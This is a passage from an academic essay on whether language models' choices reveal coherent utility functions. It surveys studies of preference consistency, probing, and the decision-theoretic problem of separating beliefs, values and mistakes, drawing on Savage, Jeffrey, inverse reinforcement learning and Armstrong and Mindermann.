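In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found that these rates depend heavily on the task the model is doing when it chooses. They fitted utilities for 50 outcomes to five models in five settings. In one, the model saw only the question, and in the others it chose while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of categories stayed the same across settings, but the order within categories often changed, and the median exchange rate shifted by a factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of ten to one into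 about four to one. Rewording the prompt had a much smaller effect. In a related test that ranked countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models to the setting, and the smallest model was the least sensitive.

The model answers a bare question as a helpful assistant, just as it writes a Reddit post with opinions that suit Reddit, so its choices in both settings may reflect the task rather than its own values. Someone who uses utilities only to summarise choices can include the setting in the description of each outcome, but must then measure the function again for every new use. The differences between settings are harder for a realist to explain, because a model that relied on one stored value for an American life should give similar rates whatever it was writing.

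A similar problem arises when a model estimates somebody else's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements about a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much the person would pay. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. If a company fitted one anyway and let an agent use it to book flights, the company would be relying on numbers that depend partly on how it asked the questions.

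### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

A utility function that fits one list of outcomes may not fit new outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They call each set of seven a ladder. One example in their instructions runs from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. They kept 100 ladders after people and another model checked them.

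They then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, running each comparison 20 times. A model should choose an excellent generator over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a mediocre one. A ladder passes against a given statement only if the model chooses each version at least as often as the next worse one. Each model took 3,000 of these tests, and some took them twice, once answering immediately and once after writing out their reasoning.

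| Model | Tests passed without reasoning | Tests passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger models were not consistently more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters passed 60.0% of its tests. Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, by 17 to 33 percentage points, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Developers have since released more capable models, and we can't predict from the ladders how those would do.

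The scores can make models look worse than they are, because a model fails the whole test if it makes one reversal anywhere on a ladder. If a model got each of the six steps between the seven versions wrong 8% of the time, independently, it would pass about 61% of its tests (0.92⁶). The average pass rate across all the models and settings was 59.5%.

Pass rates can also make models look better than they are, because a model passes if it ignores the differences between versions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed little from one version to the next. When it used reasoning, a statistical test found a clear upward trend in only 58% of its comparisons, the lowest share for any model. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the pass rate but made clear trends less common. Some of the increase in pass rates may therefore come from models consistently choosing the same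 side regardless of the version. That is coherent if the other option is much better or worse than every version, but it doesn't show that the model weighs the improvements between versions correctly.

### Cycles, gaps or noise

When models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. So if a model usually chooses the mediocre generator over a holiday, but the holiday over an excellent generator, its choices probably form a cycle, because it would usually also choose the excellent generator over the mediocre one. Someone could use such choices to run a money pump. But if the model chooses the mediocre generator over the holiday 90% of the time and the excellent generator over the holiday 85% of the time, it fails the test even though its usual choices contain no cycle.

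Random variation between trials is probably not the main cause of the failures. Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and they report that models tended to make the same choice in nearly every trial of a given pair. They also argue that noise would affect all topics equally, whereas models answering without reasoning passed 68% of tests about life and species and only 38% of those about personal freedom.

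This second argument is weak. In Thurstone's model, noise matters most when two outcomes are close in value, so we should expect more failures on subjects where many comparisons are close. The samples are also small, with four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom. And a language model can respond to incidental wording the same way every time. Repeating the question wouldn't remove that error, but averaging over several paraphrases of each version might.

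Some failures could come from preferential gaps, which forced-choice prompts can make look like incoherence. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue that such prompts mix real preferences with effects of the question format, and they tested 24 models with formats that include a neutral answer. A neutral answer alone would not distinguish a gap from indifference. That also requires improved versions of the options, which the ladders already supply, so researchers could combine the two methods.

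### Testing the axioms directly

Other researchers start by testing the axioms instead of fitting a utility function. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models satisfied them more often when they reasoned before answering. In a closer examination of one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, the model's choices switched sharply to a gamble when its average payoff passed the certain sum. For example, a model like this could choose a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5 after working out that the gamble is worth $10 on average. Qwen3-4B also showed little of the loss aversion or distorted weighting of probabilities that Kahneman and Tversky found in people.

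The model strongly avoided bets with unknown odds, as people did in Ellsberg's experiment. When a prompt told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however favourable the odds. The main result is therefore narrower than it first appears. A model that recognises a textbook problem and calculates the answer will satisfy the axioms on problems of that kind, but most decisions don't come with the payoffs and probabilities written out. Reasoning lets the model apply expected-value maximisation as a rule, but that doesn't show that it uses the same rule to choose between a river and a library.

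*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) studied twelve models that answer without reasoning. The models chose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. Eleven models made highly transitive choices, with scores between 0.957 and 1, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. Every model chose an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts.

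These scores do not reflect a strong bias towards one position. When both options were the same investment, most models put nearly all their probability on one of the two labels, so Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders before testing transitivity. Their "completeness" score measures how often the model gives a permitted answer such as A or B, which has little to do with the completeness axiom.

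The models did worst on a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Under this condition, adding a third investment that is worse than the original two shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. GPT-4o scored 0.301 on this test. On Buchanan and Foster's scale, that score on a single comparison would mean the odds changed by a factor of between five and six. The models' order of preference was more stable than the strength of their preferences, which is a problem for inferring utilities from choice frequencies.

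Buchanan and Foster still found a simple function that describes each model's attitude to risk:

V = μ − β·(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means more caution. Take a risky investment with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one with 5% and 10%. GPT-4o's β is about 0.007, which gives the risky investment a value of 3 and the safer one about 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a β of about 0.005, and its values are 5 and about 4.4. The fitted functions thus recommend different investments to the same customer. The fit was much looser for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for GPT-4o, so this is a rough guide to what the model would choose.

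*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes stricter tests. A researcher could give a model a budget to spend on securities that each pay out only if a particular event happens, and vary the prices. A theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito states exactly which patterns of purchases fit some set of probabilities together with a utility function in which extra money adds less utility as wealth grows. Andrews found no study that had applied such a test to language models. A model that passed would fit the as-if reading for those purchases. But Andrews stresses that passing would not show that the model's goals are good, because a model can pursue terrible goals coherently.

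### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

If the realist reading is right, a model should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven models. It first fitted utilities to each model's choices among policies and among lives saved across different countries, religions and animal species. These utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%.

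The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of AI judges compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the promised outcomes. In further comparisons, Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt.

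| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as reward, instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to try hard | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome as reward, instead of none | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and larger gaps in utility made no difference. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

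An expected-utility maximiser could produce the same result if effort didn't lower its utility, because it would write as well as it could for any worthwhile outcome, whatever the size of the reward. But the models were not writing as well as they could. An instruction to try hard improved their work over the ordinary prompt, while the preferred rewards did not.

A model might also care about the outcome but doubt that the sponsor would keep its promise. The experiment can't exclude this, although models don't simply ignore the promises, since harmful rewards made their writing worse. That effect could come from training against helping with harmful projects. The result is a good reason not to treat a fitted utility as a desire that drives everything a model does, but it is weaker evidence that models have no such desires. Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable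 models available.

Models' preferences predict some of their other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared how models rank various entities with how the models behaved. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, donation advice and refusals followed the models' preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. This makes sense if advice and refusals express much the same judgement as the original choices. Effort on an unrelated essay also requires the model to treat the outcome as a goal and the essay as a means to it.

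*Value Leakage* (2026) complicates this explanation. It reports that when a task led to a donation, models persisted for different lengths of time depending on who would receive the money. Rewards may therefore affect persistence over many steps even if they don't affect the quality of a short piece of writing. Zhou and Ackerman's result is also only partly reassuring about the exchange rates, because biased advice can do harm whether or not it comes from a desire.

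### Why training by reward need not install a utility function

Developers train language models to score highly on a reward, but the reward is part of the training process and need not be something the model wants. In a typical case, the model writes an answer, a separate program scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The finished model can run without the scoring program. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing the reward with the model's own values. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) explains that engineers typically take the objective as given and look for a policy that does well by it, while economists try to infer people's objectives from their behavior.

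The difference between following a rule and using stored values shows up only when something changes. For example, two robots each start at the left end of a corridor of five squares and earn a reward for reaching the right end. The first follows the rule "step right". The second stores a value for each square and heads for the square with the highest value. Both earn the full reward every time, so training on that reward does not favour the second. But if the reward moves to the middle square and both robots learn this, the second can update its values and stop there, while the first walks past.

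Training can favour the second kind of robot. If the prize moved in every run, and the robots learned its position at the start, the first kind would often fail. Some training methods also store values explicitly. In Q-learning, for example, a system estimates the total future reward from each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Such a system uses something close to a utility function, although its estimates may be wrong in situations it never met in training. Other methods adjust the policy directly, and the finished system doesn't need such estimates to act.

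Buchanan and Foster showed that developers can train a model to choose as if it had a particular utility function. They chose a target value of β, calculated how strongly their formula would favour one investment over the other in each pair, and trained a Llama model to match. The model's choices then fitted the target closely. But the training didn't require the model to calculate μ − β·(σ² + μ²), and it could have learned a different method that gives nearly the same answers for these investments.

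### Looking for values inside the model

To support the realist reading, researchers need to look inside a model as it chooses. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from a model's internal activity. Their probes predicted the fitted utilities of outcomes, and in larger models they did almost as well as fitting the choices directly. But a model could contain this information without using it. The recordings of monkeys choosing between juices raised the same doubt, until researchers stimulated the neurons and the choices changed.

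*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes probes trained to predict which of two tasks a model will choose. The probes identified a pattern of activity that followed the models' preferences as these shifted across prompts. According to a summary by MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, the pattern can also be used to steer choices. A probe trained on the ordinary assistant predicted and steered the choices of other characters the model played, including an evil one whose preferences were roughly opposite to the assistant's.

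This is the best evidence so far that something like a value helps cause a model's choices. But if the same mechanism serves both the assistant and the evil character, the model has a shared way of representing preferences rather than a single set of preferences. The experiment also included only choices between tasks, not gambles, so it doesn't show whether a model weights this signal by probability, as maximising expected utility requires.

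## Whether choices reveal separate beliefs, values and mistakes

An agent's choices alone don't determine both how likely it thinks each state of the world is and how much it values each outcome, although Savage's theorem seems to derive both from them. A state affects expected utility only through its probability multiplied by the utility of what happens in it. If we raise a state's probability and scale down the utilities in that state to match, the product stays the same, and so does every choice.

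### One set of choices, two sets of beliefs

Suppose someone prefers the beach to a museum for Saturday, when it may be sunny or rainy. Two descriptions fit this person equally well.

| Description | Act | Utility in sun | Utility in rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% sun, 50% rain | Beach | 10 | 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| 50% sun, 50% rain | Museum | 4 | 4 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 |
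| 80% sun, 20% rain | Beach | 6.25 | 0 | 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 5 |
| 80% sun, 20% rain | Museum | 2.5 | 10 | 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 |

To replace the even odds with 80% and 20%, we multiply every utility in the sun by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and every utility in the rain by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general rule. If a state's probability changes from P to P′, each outcome in that state gets the new utility

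u′ = u × P/P′.

The rule works for any new probabilities that give every state a chance above zero. It preserves the expected utility of every act, so no choice among acts can show whether this person expects sun.

When two descriptions of a person's beliefs and values fit the same choices, the difference between them matters little on the as-if reading, which treats both as summaries of those choices. A realist has to treat them as rival claims about what the person thinks. *Realism and representations in decision theory* sides with the realist, arguing that two descriptions can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

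### What Savage had to assume

Savage gets a unique answer by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. This excludes the 80% description, in which the museum is worth 2.5 in the sun and 10 in the rain. But Savage's axioms require only that the agent rank outcomes the same way in every state, which doesn't imply that the utilities are the same. Someone who always prefers more money to less can meet this requirement even if a dollar matters far more to them in one state than in another.

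Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. Buying it would lose her $10,000 if he recovers and gain her $90,000 if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery, because 0.9 × 10,000 = 0.1 × 90,000. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is then worth nine times as much to her, the same indifference implies that she thinks he has a 50% chance, and if it is worth 81 times as much, a 10% chance.

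Her choices obey Savage's axioms in all three cases. The economist Edi Karni concludes in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that nobody can test whether Savage's probabilities are a person's real beliefs, even if the person has probabilistic beliefs. *The shape of incomplete preferences* likewise calls the assumption of constant utility "ultimately arbitrary and untestable".

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the probabilities inferred from a person's choices can depend on which currency is assumed to have constant utility. Suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if one candidate wins an election and 200 yen if the other does. A trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the first wins and a dollar if the second wins. If a dollar is worth the same to the trader whoever wins, the trader thinks each candidate has an even chance. But given the exchange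 rates, the trader must also be indifferent between 100 yen if the first wins and 200 yen if the second does. If a yen is worth the same whoever wins, the trader thinks the first candidate's chance is two thirds. Both assumptions fit the trader's choices, and it is hard to see why one currency should have priority.

Describing outcomes more finely, so that "$100 with a healthy husband" and "$100 with a paralysed husband" are different outcomes, doesn't solve the problem. No prize is then the same in both states, and Savage needs prizes that are the same in both to compare probabilities. In other cases, no description gives each outcome the same utility in every state, for example if the woman would enjoy gambling only if her husband were well. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler extended Savage's framework to preferences that depend on the state, and the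 resulting probabilities are not unique.

When Aumann raised this problem in a letter, Savage called it serious but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Theorists who favour the as-if reading don't regard it as a problem. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, replies that we often want to know people's beliefs for purposes other than predicting their choices. For example, an investor may ask a property expert about future house prices without caring whether the expert will buy a house.

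### Recovering a belief with a side bet

Tsakas's solution is to have the woman bet instead on which treatment her husband received. Suppose he joined a trial in which he had a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise got a placebo. Some of her bets count only if he recovers, and others count only if he doesn't. His health is the same throughout each set of bets, so a dollar should be worth the same to her whether he got the drug or the placebo.

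Suppose her bets imply that she would be 80% sure he got the drug if he recovered, and 40% sure if he didn't. If r is her probability that he recovers, these figures must average out to the known 50%:

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5.

This gives r = 0.25, which includes the drug's possible benefit. Her probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Since he has a 50% chance of getting the placebo, she must think he would have a 10% chance of recovering on it, which is her belief about his chances without the drug.

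The method still assumes that she doesn't care which treatment he had once his health is settled. Bad side effects would make this false, but it is much easier to defend than the assumption it replaces. She must also revise her beliefs by the rules of probability, although Tsakas suggests corrections for people who don't. If there is no trial, the bets could be about whether a doctor who predicted his recovery is an expert or a charlatan.

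### Mixing probability with value

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai reports an argument by Vladimir Nesov that treats probability and utility symmetrically. Nesov scales utility so that it is positive in every world and its probability-weighted average is 1. He then multiplies each world's probability p by its utility u to get a number q. The q values are positive and add up to 1, so they also form a probability distribution. If P(A) and Q(A) are the totals of p and q over the worlds where a proposition A is true, then Q(A)/P(A) is A's desirability in Jeffrey's sense, and the agent ranks propositions by this ratio.

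Replacing P with P′ = aP + bQ and Q with Q′ = cP + dQ keeps the ranking the same as long as ad − bc is positive and the new measures stay positive. If r is the old ratio Q/P, the new ratio Q′/P′ is (c + dr)/(a + br), which increases with r whenever ad − bc is positive.

For example, if a = b = 0.5, c = 0 and d = 1, then ad − bc = 0.5, Q is unchanged, and P′ is halfway between P and Q.

| Weather | P | Utility (Q/P) | Q | P′ | New utility (Q/P′) |
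|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.350 | 0.57 |
| Cloud | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.275 | 1.09 |
| Sun | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.33 |

The ranking of combinations also stays the same. Cloud is still better than "rain or sun", though the values change from 1.2 and about 0.93 to 1.09 and about 0.97. But rain is twice as likely as sun under P and less likely than sun under P′. So we can describe the same person as a pessimist who cares a lot about the weather or as an optimist who cares less.

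This is why Bolker's theorem for Jeffrey's theory doesn't yield unique probabilities. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) note that Bolker's axioms guarantee a representation by a ratio of two measures, and the example shows how much those measures can vary while the preferences stay the same. Two probability functions that fit the same preferences can even disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. The probabilities become unique if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because P′(A) equals P(A) multiplied by a + br, which stays positive for every value of r only when b is zero.

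The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right that reasonable conditions on preferences alone do not determine a person's beliefs. The probabilities become unique if the theory also places suitable conditions on the person's judgments about which propositions are more likely. Richard Bradley instead adds preferences about conditional statements, such as "if it rains, the match is off", which also makes the probabilities unique. Both replies require more information than a preference ranking of ordinary propositions.

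### Why people divide beliefs from values

Dai asks why people divide preferences the way they do if the same preferences can be divided in many ways, and suggests two tentative answers. One is that the usual division saves work. When an agent learns something, it has to update its probabilities, but it can leave its utilities alone. An agent that stored P and Q would have to update both.

Dai also suggests that the division helps people share information. If people start with the same probabilities and differ only in their utilities, someone who has studied a subject can tell others their conclusions. Without common starting probabilities, they would have to share all the evidence so that each listener could work out what to believe. Evolution may therefore have favoured people who differed, as far as possible, in their values rather than in their starting probabilities. Both suggestions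 are plausible but speculative, and they explain why a division would be useful without showing that human brains contain one.

A reader of the post proposed that evolution keeps values fixed because an animal that revised them would leave fewer descendants. Another asked about a dog that stops barking after someone pokes it with a hot poker whenever it barks. We could say that the dog now believes barking leads to pain, or that it values barking less. If the change in its brain is just a weaker connection to whatever triggers barking, neither description is more correct than the other.

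Separating beliefs from values matters because people usually think that beliefs can be correct or incorrect but are much less willing to say this of values. Dai's example is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI work out what humanity would want under ideal conditions. The AI would replace people's false beliefs with true ones but treat their values with much more respect.

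Suppose an AI wants to help the person choosing between the beach and the museum, and knows that the chance of sun is really 50%. If it uses the 50% description, it finds no error and recommends the beach. If it uses the 80% description, it corrects the probability to 50% and keeps the utilities. The beach is then worth 0.5 × 6.25 = 3.125 and the museum 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.25, so it recommends the museum. The same choices therefore lead to opposite advice, depending on which description the AI uses.

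Nesov replied to Dai that the choice of description isn't very interesting, because it doesn't change behaviour. Dai answered that it matters for extrapolated volition, and that if it shouldn't matter, this counts against the proposal. The two recommendations show that Dai is right. Any plan to correct people's beliefs while respecting their values needs evidence about which of their attitudes are beliefs, and their choices among acts can't provide it.

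### Agents that may not have the division

Dai also suspects that some rational agents don't have separate beliefs and values. Dai's example comes from updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed. An ordinary agent revises its probabilities based on what it observes, then picks the best act. An updateless agent chooses a policy by considering what each policy would lead to in every possible world, and it still cares about worlds that its observations seem to rule out.

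Suppose one button gives an apple and another gives an orange. A third costs a penny and gives one fruit or the other, depending on a coin toss. If an agent maximises expected utility and cares only about fruit and money, the third button can't be its best choice, because an average of two values is never higher than both. But an updateless agent may prefer "an apple in the heads world and an orange in the tails world" to the same fruit in both worlds, and so pay the penny. Its preferences can't be separated into a value for each world weighted by a probability, so we can't infer from them how likely it thinks heads is.

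One could still assign utilities to whole combinations of worlds. Dai accepts that updateless agents may have some division between beliefs and values, but thinks it would be very different from the one people make. The example relies on the agent violating independence, and an updateless agent that obeyed independence could have ordinary probabilities and utilities. The theory therefore permits agents without the usual division, but doesn't show that they would be common.

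### Working backwards from behaviour

AI researchers face the same problem when they try to learn what people want by watching them. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. If someone takes the lift 90% of the time and the stairs 10%, the usual formula makes the reward for the lift ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 units higher.

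Inferring preferences from behaviour can work well in practice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. The paper also explains why behaviour alone can't determine a reward. With ten situations and three acts in each, a policy consists of only 20 independent probabilities, but by the paper's count, the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it involve 321 unknown numbers.

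Researchers separate beliefs from values by making assumptions about one of them. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real odds, then infer the rewards from their choices. Sometimes they can assume the rewards and infer the beliefs instead. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game when they serve, so researchers treated that reward as known and used the players' serves to infer their beliefs about where to aim.

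Without such assumptions, a reward can fit someone's choices perfectly and still be useless for predicting what they would do if their acts had different results. One such reward is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes each act. In the lift example, this gives about −0.11 for the lift and −2.30 for the stairs, which reproduces the 90% exactly. But it also predicts that the person would still take the lift 90% of the time after it stopped reaching their floor. Watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can rule out such rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that it can also determine the true reward up to a constant, assuming we know how the person chooses acts given their rewards.

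### Adding mistakes

People make systematic mistakes, so we usually don't know how their choices follow from their values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what we could infer from a person's behaviour if we knew neither their reward function nor how they plan. They define a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skills and biases. If π is the person's policy, any planner p and reward function R with p(R) = π fit the behaviour.

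Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because we can always combine it with a planner that ignores rewards and returns π. Suppose someone exercises and eats well but always takes the lift. A sensible account might be that they want to be fit and have one bad habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's formal alternatives include these:

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the person |
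|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts this way regardless |
| Takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each act in π, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each act in π, 0 for any other | Hates everything they do and always does it |
| Sensible planner, applied to the reward with its sign reversed | Sensible reward with its sign reversed | Wants to be unfit and works against this, except by taking the lift |

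The rewards of 1 and 0 are much like those in Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. Observing more behavior can't help us choose between these accounts, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy. They also cite a result showing that if any reward might be the true one, then whatever an AI does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

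### Why simplicity doesn't pick the sensible account

When several theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of the planner and reward.

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the policy by applying one to the other. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
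2. A few lines of code are enough to build each of the first three pairs in the table from the policy. They are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. The sensible pair contains a great deal of extra information, such as how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. It is therefore more complex.

The reversed version of the sensible pair needs a separate argument. It gives the opposite reward but is about as simple, because it adds only two minus signs.

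The first two steps depend on the programming language, as Fernandez's test of goal-directedness does, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their proof to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, a restriction that seems fair. The third step is only a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, so a policy alone doesn't determine which judgement to adopt. In the anchoring experiments, for instance, a sensible account would have to state how much of each student's price for a keyboard was a mistake.

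The third step could be wrong. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour worked by storing what the person wants and then planning imperfectly to get it, the sensible pair would be about as simple as the others. We still couldn't use simplicity to decide which reward to use.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two theories in physics that always make identical predictions. We can use either, so it doesn't matter which is right. With preferences it does matter, because an AI that tries to make someone fit will act very differently from one that tries to make them unfit.

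### What could separate wants from mistakes

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which they didn't learn from observation. One might be that people rarely do the exact opposite of what they want, which would exclude the last two rows of the table. Another might be that someone who regrets a choice probably made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions and enough data would make it possible to infer the rest. Nobody has yet produced an agreed list, and the earlier disagreement over Allais's choices shows that people don't always share assumptions.

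Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, because speaking is also behaviour. In this framework, saying "I wish I'd taken the stairs" is one more act in the policy, and a planner that reverses everything would make people say the opposite of what they mean. To use the statement as evidence, we have to make the very reasonable but normative assumption that people usually try to tell the truth.

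The result concerns only what can be inferred from a policy, so it doesn't apply to evidence from inside the agent. Two systems with the same policy can work in different ways, like the two robots in the corridor, and intervening on neurons or on a language model's internal activity can help show which mechanism produces a choice. But someone must still decide whether a signal that drives the choice is a desire or a bad habit.

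### When the assumed mistakes are nearly right

Most research on inverse reinforcement learning since 2018 still assumes a particular kind of planner, and some of it examines what happens when that assumption is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people don't choose as the model assumes, the calculation still gives a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be their real one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns that wrong assumptions about the form of the reward can invalidate conclusions about what would happen under a new policy.

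Small errors in assumptions about how someone chooses can be harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert whose choices are more or less random than the learner assumes. The resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the loss to about a quarter. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies a demonstrator who is still learning which of four options pays best. When the observer was wrong about the demonstrator's initial uncertainty, the errors were largest early on and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds, as the demonstrator's experience came to outweigh its starting assumptions.

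These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's, because the observer already has nearly the right planner and is wrong only about a number in it. They are encouraging for tasks where people are roughly competent, such as driving. They don't help when people make the same mistake every time, because an observer who assumes noisy rationality will interpret the habit as a strong preference.

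Combining several kinds of evidence may help. *MAVRL* (2026), for example, learns a single reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and decisions to stop an agent. But each kind of feedback needs its own assumption about the mistakes people make when giving it. The observer can also be mistaken about what people believe. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore examines which acts remain possible in a new situation given everything the agent might believe, rather than trying to identify the agent's model of the world.

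An apparent mistake may also come from gaps in the observer's records. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical records often leave out things the doctor could see. A doctor who withholds a standard drug may look careless on paper, but may have noticed that the patient was too frail for it. Benac and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's decisions look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation. But a small change might also make a real error look optimal, so someone who knows the ward still has to judge what the doctor probably saw.

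## Whether values can be separated from the way an agent decides

An AI that helps people get what they want by better means than their own has to adopt their values but not their way of choosing. This assumes that someone could write down an agent's values separately from how the agent decides, and give them to any decision procedure, which would then pursue the same ends. This separation thesis goes further than separating beliefs from values, because it also separates both from the rule that combines them.

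*Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, argues that people don't fit the usual picture, in which values are separate from beliefs and an independent decision theory uses both to guide action. Many people, for example, deny new evidence that threatens their political values or examine it more harshly than other evidence. This makes values harder to isolate, though it doesn't show that people have no distinct values.

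### Paying for a rescue that has already happened

In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver who is good at predicting people will take the hitchhiker to town only in return for payment on arrival. Once they reach town, the hitchhiker has nothing more to gain by paying.

Silas Barta's 2010 post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* simplifies the case. The rescuer, Omega, predicts perfectly and wants one cent. Omega and the person it rescues never speak, so the survivor has made no promise. Omega rescues only people who would pay and leaves the rest to die, so every survivor pays. Barta offers two explanations for this. The survivors may care about Omega as well as themselves, or they may be selfish and have an unusual way of deciding.

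| What the survivor values | How the survivor decides | Pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own welfare | Picks the act with the best results from now on | No |
| Only their own welfare | Picks the policy that does best overall, counting its effect on Omega's prediction | Yes |
| Their own welfare and, more than a cent's worth, Omega's gain | Picks the act with the best results from now on | Yes |

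We can't tell which explanation is right by watching someone pay, but they lead to different behavior if we transfer the survivor's values to a new decision procedure. Suppose an AI takes over the survivor's decisions and considers only what happens from now on. It will pay if we gave it the caring values and keep the cent if we gave it the selfish ones.

Being someone who pays can be better even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. Suppose survival is worth L, paying costs c, and Omega is right 60% of the time. Someone who would pay can expect 0.6(L − c), and someone who would refuse can expect 0.4L. Being someone who pays is therefore better whenever L is more than three times c.

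### Is the selfish explanation simpler?

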